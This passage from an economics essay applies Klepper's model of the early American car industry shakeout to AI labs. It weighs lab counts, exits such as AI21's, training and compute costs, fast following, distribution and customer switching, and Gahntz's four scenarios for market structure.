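Anthropic closely resembles the car spinoffs that Klepper studied. Its founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its increasingly commercial direction. By November 2024, xAI and Anthropic, which both had founders from OpenAI, ranked third and fourth on a leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers. xAI took only 17 months to reach third place. Founders are still leaving the large labs. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started Discovery Loop with other former senior Google employees, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news feed. The company wants to speed up scientific progress with AI and may or may not train its own foundation models.

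In each of the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals, a large company hired the key people and licensed the technology but did not buy the business. *Two Ways to Die, One Way to Live* interprets this as a sign that the large companies saw little value in the businesses themselves. It also points out that the structure avoids antitrust review, which could be reason enough to use it. Such deals make it hard to date a company's exit, because the company can keep operating after losing its leading people, as Character.AI did with its chatbot service.

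Few American carmakers left the industry by merger. In several of the best-known exits from AI, people and technology went to a much larger company. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the press gives little coverage to obscure labs that close.

Takeovers don't always reduce the number of labs. When SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI, the total stayed the same because SpaceX had no lab of its own. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, lists a merger of SpaceX and Tesla worth more than $3.3 trillion, which would put xAI in a still larger company. Amazon's retreat wouldn't change the number of firms either, since PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* (2026) describes a plan to drop several in-house models, but not all of them.

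AI21, an Israeli company, is the hardest case to classify. In May 2026 it laid off 110 of its 180 employees and stopped selling its language models, though Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* adds that the remaining staff would keep improving the models' algorithms. Calcalist reported that the company had concluded that selling models alone did not bring in enough dependable revenue. It had raised about $336 million, compared with $63 billion for OpenAI and $46 billion for Anthropic. One of its three founders, Amnon Shashua, decided to leave, according to Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*. In a Hebrew interview for Globes, Gilad (2026) reported that the other two were still running the company in November and had a new product. Smith's list of carmakers excluded firms that did not sell to the public, and by that rule AI21 left the industry in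 May.

### How many labs there are

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra saw one clear leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. That model is a fixed standard, which existing labs pass as their models improve, so the count doesn't mean that 15 labs had entered in between.

*Two Ways to Die, One Way to Live* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, was tracking 51 model creators by May 2026. This is the closest match to Klepper's 272 carmakers, since both figures include producers far behind the leaders. But Klepper counted only American firms, and the 51 include companies from several countries. Many more companies build products on other companies' models. Harvard D3, a Harvard institute that studies business and technology, puts the number of active firms selling AI applications at roughly 1,600.

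Some companies fall between these groups. Cognition trained its coding model SWE-2.1 from an open-weight model made by the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* reported in late November 2026. It would therefore be included in a count of companies that release models, but not in a count of those that train one from scratch. 01.AI moved from one group to the other. Korinek and Vipra listed it among the labs close behind the leaders in November 2024. Four months later it stopped pre-training, the costly first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and began selling systems based on the models of another Chinese lab, DeepSeek.

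These figures aren't enough to tell whether the number of labs has peaked. The counts of 16 and 51 use different definitions, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. Exits aren't a reliable sign of a peak either, because carmakers were failing in large numbers even while their total was rising. For many years more than 10% of carmakers left the industry annually, which among 51 labs would be about five a year. The table lists between one and three exits in each year from 2024 to 2026, though a full list would have more. Lakhani's comparison with the 1900s is plausible on this evidence, but so is a comparison with a date just after the peak.

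The number of new entrants may signal a shakeout earlier than the total number of firms. Among carmakers, entry peaked two years before the total did, and soon fell sharply. A similar drop in new labs, followed by several years in which more labs left than entered, would be good evidence that a shakeout had begun. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion suggests that well-known founders, at least, could still get money to enter in December 2026.

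## Do scale, compute and distribution work for AI labs as they did for carmakers?

Klepper's explanation of the car shakeout applies to AI only if large labs have the advantages that large carmakers had. Whether they do depends on how much size lowers costs, how fast rivals copy, who controls supplies, whether customers stay, and whether AI is a single market.

### Scale

Large carmakers could spread the cost of research over more cars. The equivalent cost for an AI lab is training a model. Using the trained model to answer a request, known as inference, costs little. Korinek and Vipra add that one model can edit text, write code and plan a holiday, so a lab can spread its training costs across many industries.

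Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power to train frontier models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. The more a competitive model costs, the fewer labs a market of a given size can support. They think this increasingly pushes the market towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market at a lower cost than two or more could. But sales are growing too, and they don't predict whether costs or sales will grow faster.

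Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs matter only relative to demand. If two labs with the same cost per request split the market, they spend as much in total on answering requests as one lab would. The only added cost is training a second model, and it stays the same however large the market is. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at roughly $100 million and repeat a guess of $1 billion for GPT-5. They expected OpenAI to take in more than $13 billion in 2025, so if that guess is right, training a second GPT-5 would cost less than 8% of OpenAI's revenue for the year.

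That percentage is too low, because $1 billion covers one training run and leaves out salaries, failed experiments and work on the next model. A lab that stops paying for these soon falls behind, so they are fixed costs too. Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, covers more of these costs. Compute and infrastructure took 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, based on the figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That includes inference as well as training, so computing power for training took at most 55%. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, twelve times the figure a year earlier, and operating expenses of $17.5 billion.

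Demand for OpenAI's products has grown as well. Its revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year by March 2026, according to a news report that Goldstein and Salib cite. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), up from the 900 million in Goldstein and Salib's essay.

The market can support roughly sR/F equal-sized labs, where R is the market's yearly revenue, s is the share of it left after paying for inference, and F is each lab's yearly cost of staying at the frontier. With invented figures of $200 billion for R, 60% for s and $30 billion for F, that is four labs. The number stays at four if R and F both triple.

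Fixed costs may well grow as fast as revenue, because labs choose how much to spend. In the worked example of Klepper's model, a firm that makes twice as many cars does best by spending four times as much on research. Leading labs may likewise spend their extra revenue on larger models, so a growing market won't necessarily support more labs. Goldstein and Salib don't account for this in their argument.

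AI could also make the leaders better at research. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that a lab with better internal models would build its next model faster and could widen its lead over rivals. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, published in November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic makes using AI to speed up research the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals otherwise.

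This strengthens the leaders' advantage if they keep their best research tools to themselves. The effect is much weaker if they sell those tools to everyone, or if smaller labs speed up just as much. METR's estimate covers only one lab, so it doesn't show whether the leaders' advantage is growing. Scale seems to favor large AI labs at least as much as it favored large carmakers, which is a reason to expect few frontier labs. But the published costs don't show that one lab could serve the whole market more cheaply than several.

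### Imitation

Goldstein and Salib's main evidence against lasting dominance is fast following, in which a rival matches the leader's product months later at a much lower development cost. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after spending over $100 million to train it. In late 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that it had trained a better model for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

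There are two reasons to expect other labs to keep catching up quickly with the leaders. By one estimate, the cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. Each further step in ability also takes far more computing power than the last, so a lab with much less computing power can still come close to the leaders' ability.

If the cost halves every eight months, waiting three months lowers it by 23% and waiting six months lowers it by 41%. That explains only part of the saving for labs that follow closely at a small fraction of the leader's cost. They must also be accepting a slightly worse model or learning from the leader's methods and outputs.

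Followers were close behind in December 2026. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The gap in ability can grow even if the gap in months does not. If the leaders now improve twice as fast as before, a model three months behind today is as far behind in ability as one six months behind used to be.

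Goldstein and Salib infer from this evidence that competition will last, but the evidence is much stronger against a monopoly than against a shakeout. Most firms fail in Klepper's model even though copying is free. Goldstein and Salib count roughly four firms at the frontier, and they describe a possible 2045 in which four leading AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year with profit margins of around 1%. Nobody in that market earns monopoly profits, but dozens of labs could have failed by then. Thin margins would make it harder for a small lab to recover even modest costs.

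The speed of copying still matters, because fast copying narrows the gap between large and small firms but also makes leading less worthwhile. In the earlier worked example, research adds 25, after its cost, to the profit of the firm making 10 cars and 1 to that of the firm making two. If rivals copy each improvement after a quarter of a period instead of a full one, both gains fall to a sixteenth, or about 1.6 and 0.06, because each improvement earns money for a shorter time and firms therefore do less research.

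The frontier labs evidently still think a short lead is worth paying for. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan. That was less than 4% of its third-quarter revenue.

Some followers also don't need to make money from their models. Meta gave its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising. Open-weight models can therefore survive a shakeout as long as a rich company or a government pays for them. Carmakers competing with the industry's leaders could not count on that kind of funding.

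### Compute

Early carmakers needed little capital because they assembled parts made by independent machine shops and could often pay for them after selling the cars. A supplier sometimes became a rival. The Dodge brothers made most of Ford's early mechanical parts before launching their own car in 1914. But a carmaker could usually find another machine shop.

AI labs have fewer suppliers to choose from than the early carmakers did. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that in early 2024 Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-center graphics chips, the kind most labs use. Labs without enough data centers of their own rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop models. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI among the suppliers that Anthropic has promised to pay. Anthropic's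 spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, total about $895.4 billion, or 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Anthropic's compute deal with SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, is its most exposed. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. Much of the replacement capacity will arrive after those dates. In addition, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are conditional or open to termination. SpaceX has a strong reason not to cut Anthropic off, because it would give up as much as $37 billion a year. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

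In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj forecast a concentrated market because of this kind of dependence. They draw on the economist David Teece's 1986 theory of who profits from an invention. They doubt that patents and secrecy will keep rivals out for long, since the underlying science is public and engineers change jobs.

Complementary assets, the other things a lab needs to sell its models, are harder to copy. They include computing power, the capacity to serve users, safety procedures, benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), private training data and user feedback. Because established companies control several of these, Azoulay and colleagues expect newcomers to build applications on the large companies' models, much as app developers depend on the companies that make smartphone operating systems.

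They also mention an informal estimate that running ChatGPT cost more each week than training GPT-4 had cost in total. If that is right, training is a small part of the total cost, as Goldstein and Salib argue, but a lab that copies a model cheaply may still be unable to serve a hundred million people.

Goldstein and Salib point out that Google had money, data centers and the transformer in 2017, and that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. To do so, both newcomers relied on large technology companies, which sold them access to scarce assets and took stakes in return. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google's parent company invested in Anthropic.

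Compute is therefore a higher barrier to entry than car parts were. It may prevent AI from ever having as many serious producers as the car industry had in 1909, which would leave fewer to fail.

### Distribution

Carmakers sold through local dealers, who also repaired the cars, and a newcomer had to recruit dealers of its own. Credit gave the large firms another advantage. General Motors set up a company in 1919 to finance its dealers and customers, and Ford did the same in 1928.

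The AI equivalents of carmakers' distribution channels are default placement in products people already use, popular apps, and contracts with businesses. Google and Microsoft have put AI into their email and office software. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the two companies could also favor their own models in their web browsers, as they already favor their own search engines.

All of this matters for early entry because Klepper assumes that firms keep the customers they had in the previous period. Suppose instead that every customer chooses afresh each time, so that qᵢₜ₋₁ = 0. The profit formula becomes

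Πᵢₜ = [pₜ − cₜ + aᵢ g(rᵢₜ)] Δqᵢₜ − rᵢₜ − m(Δqᵢₜ)

It doesn't depend on the firm's past, so a firm founded 20 years ago and one founded today will do the same research and make the same number of sales if they are equally good at research. The table uses the earlier example, with g(r) = √r and p − c = 3, and adds a cost of growing equal to half the square of the sales a firm adds.

| | Firm that keeps 10 customers | Any firm that keeps none |
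|---|---|---|
| Sales added | 16 | 6 |
| Total sales | 26 | 6 |
| Research spending | 169 | 9 |
| Margin per sale | 16 | 6 |
| Cost of growing | 128 | 18 |
| Profit | 119 | 9 |

The older firm earns 119 if its 10 customers stay. If they leave, it earns 9, the same as a newcomer. But free switching does not guarantee a market with many firms. If growing cost half as much in this example, a firm's profit would keep rising as it sold more. The lab with the best model could then take most of the market in one period and lose it in the next.

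Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company has long commitments to its suppliers, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Market shares have also shifted. Korinek and Vipra put OpenAI's and Microsoft's products at 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion, or almost $19 billion a year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's annual rate in March. OpenAI's head start didn't stop Anthropic from growing, although many of Anthropic's customers were probably new to AI and had no supplier to leave.

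Surveys suggest that few businesses switch AI suppliers, though many use several. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, reported in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that 11% of companies had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one. Another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, found in 2025 that 37% of the executives it surveyed were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. A company with several suppliers can move most of its work between them without formally switching, so the 11% figure probably understates how much business moves.

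Consumers may be less likely to switch. Korinek and Vipra argue that habit protects a dominant lab and that flat monthly fees discourage people from subscribing to more than one service. An existing audience can also greatly help a latecomer such as Google, which had 7% of spending in 2023. Its parent company said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

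A large user base could also improve the product, since labs can train on what users type. Goldstein and Salib think this matters little now that labs rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. For this kind of training, good problems are scarcer than user data. Korinek and Vipra also say that user data is not the main source of improvement.

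Car buyers could switch makes, as Ford's decline showed. Business customers of AI labs seem able to switch even more easily, because they can split their work among several suppliers and change the split at any time. So early entry is probably worth less to an AI lab than it was to a carmaker, at least in sales to businesses.

### One market or several

The American laser industry began in the early 1960s and avoided a shakeout for more than 30 years, during which the number of firms kept growing. Surgeons, factories and laboratories needed different kinds of lasers, and success with one kind gave a firm little help in making another, so no firm could spread its research over the whole market. Ajay Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper found in *Latent Submarket Dynamics and Industry Evolution* (2014) that a shakeout came once a new kind of solid-state laser could do the work of several older kinds.

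AI began with something closer to that new laser, since a foundation model can do many jobs. Adapting one to a particular field costs far less than training it, so a large lab can enter a specialist's market cheaply. Goldstein and Salib note that people may prefer one model for coding and another for mathematics, and pay for both. That can keep several general labs in business, but it doesn't stop them from competing in every field. A specialist is safer where it has data that the large labs can't get, such as a manufacturer's production records.

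National policy also divides the market. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Korinek and Vipra report that China, the United States and the European Union have each put tens of billions of dollars into their own chip industries. Countries that insist on domestic AI could sustain labs that would fail in open competition. A few labs might then survive in each bloc, leaving more labs worldwide but not much more choice for any one buyer. Open-weight models weaken these divisions because they cross borders easily, as Cognition's use of a Moonshot model shows.

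*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts the possible outcomes into four scenarios, based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive model.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Who gains most, apart from chip and compute suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Developers and distributors of applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with an opening for application developers |
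| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general uses | Low | Companies with private data and a place in a particular industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier labs and large technology companies |

Gahntz expects chip and compute suppliers to do well in all four scenarios. Frontier AI currently requires a lot of capital, which favors Brent Crude AI or Big AI. Brent Crude AI is the closest to Klepper's car industry, since rivals can copy the product but only a few firms are large enough to make it profitably. Big AI becomes more likely if AI-assisted research lets the leaders widen their lead. Both scenarios would probably leave few frontier labs, but Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the labs' valuations.
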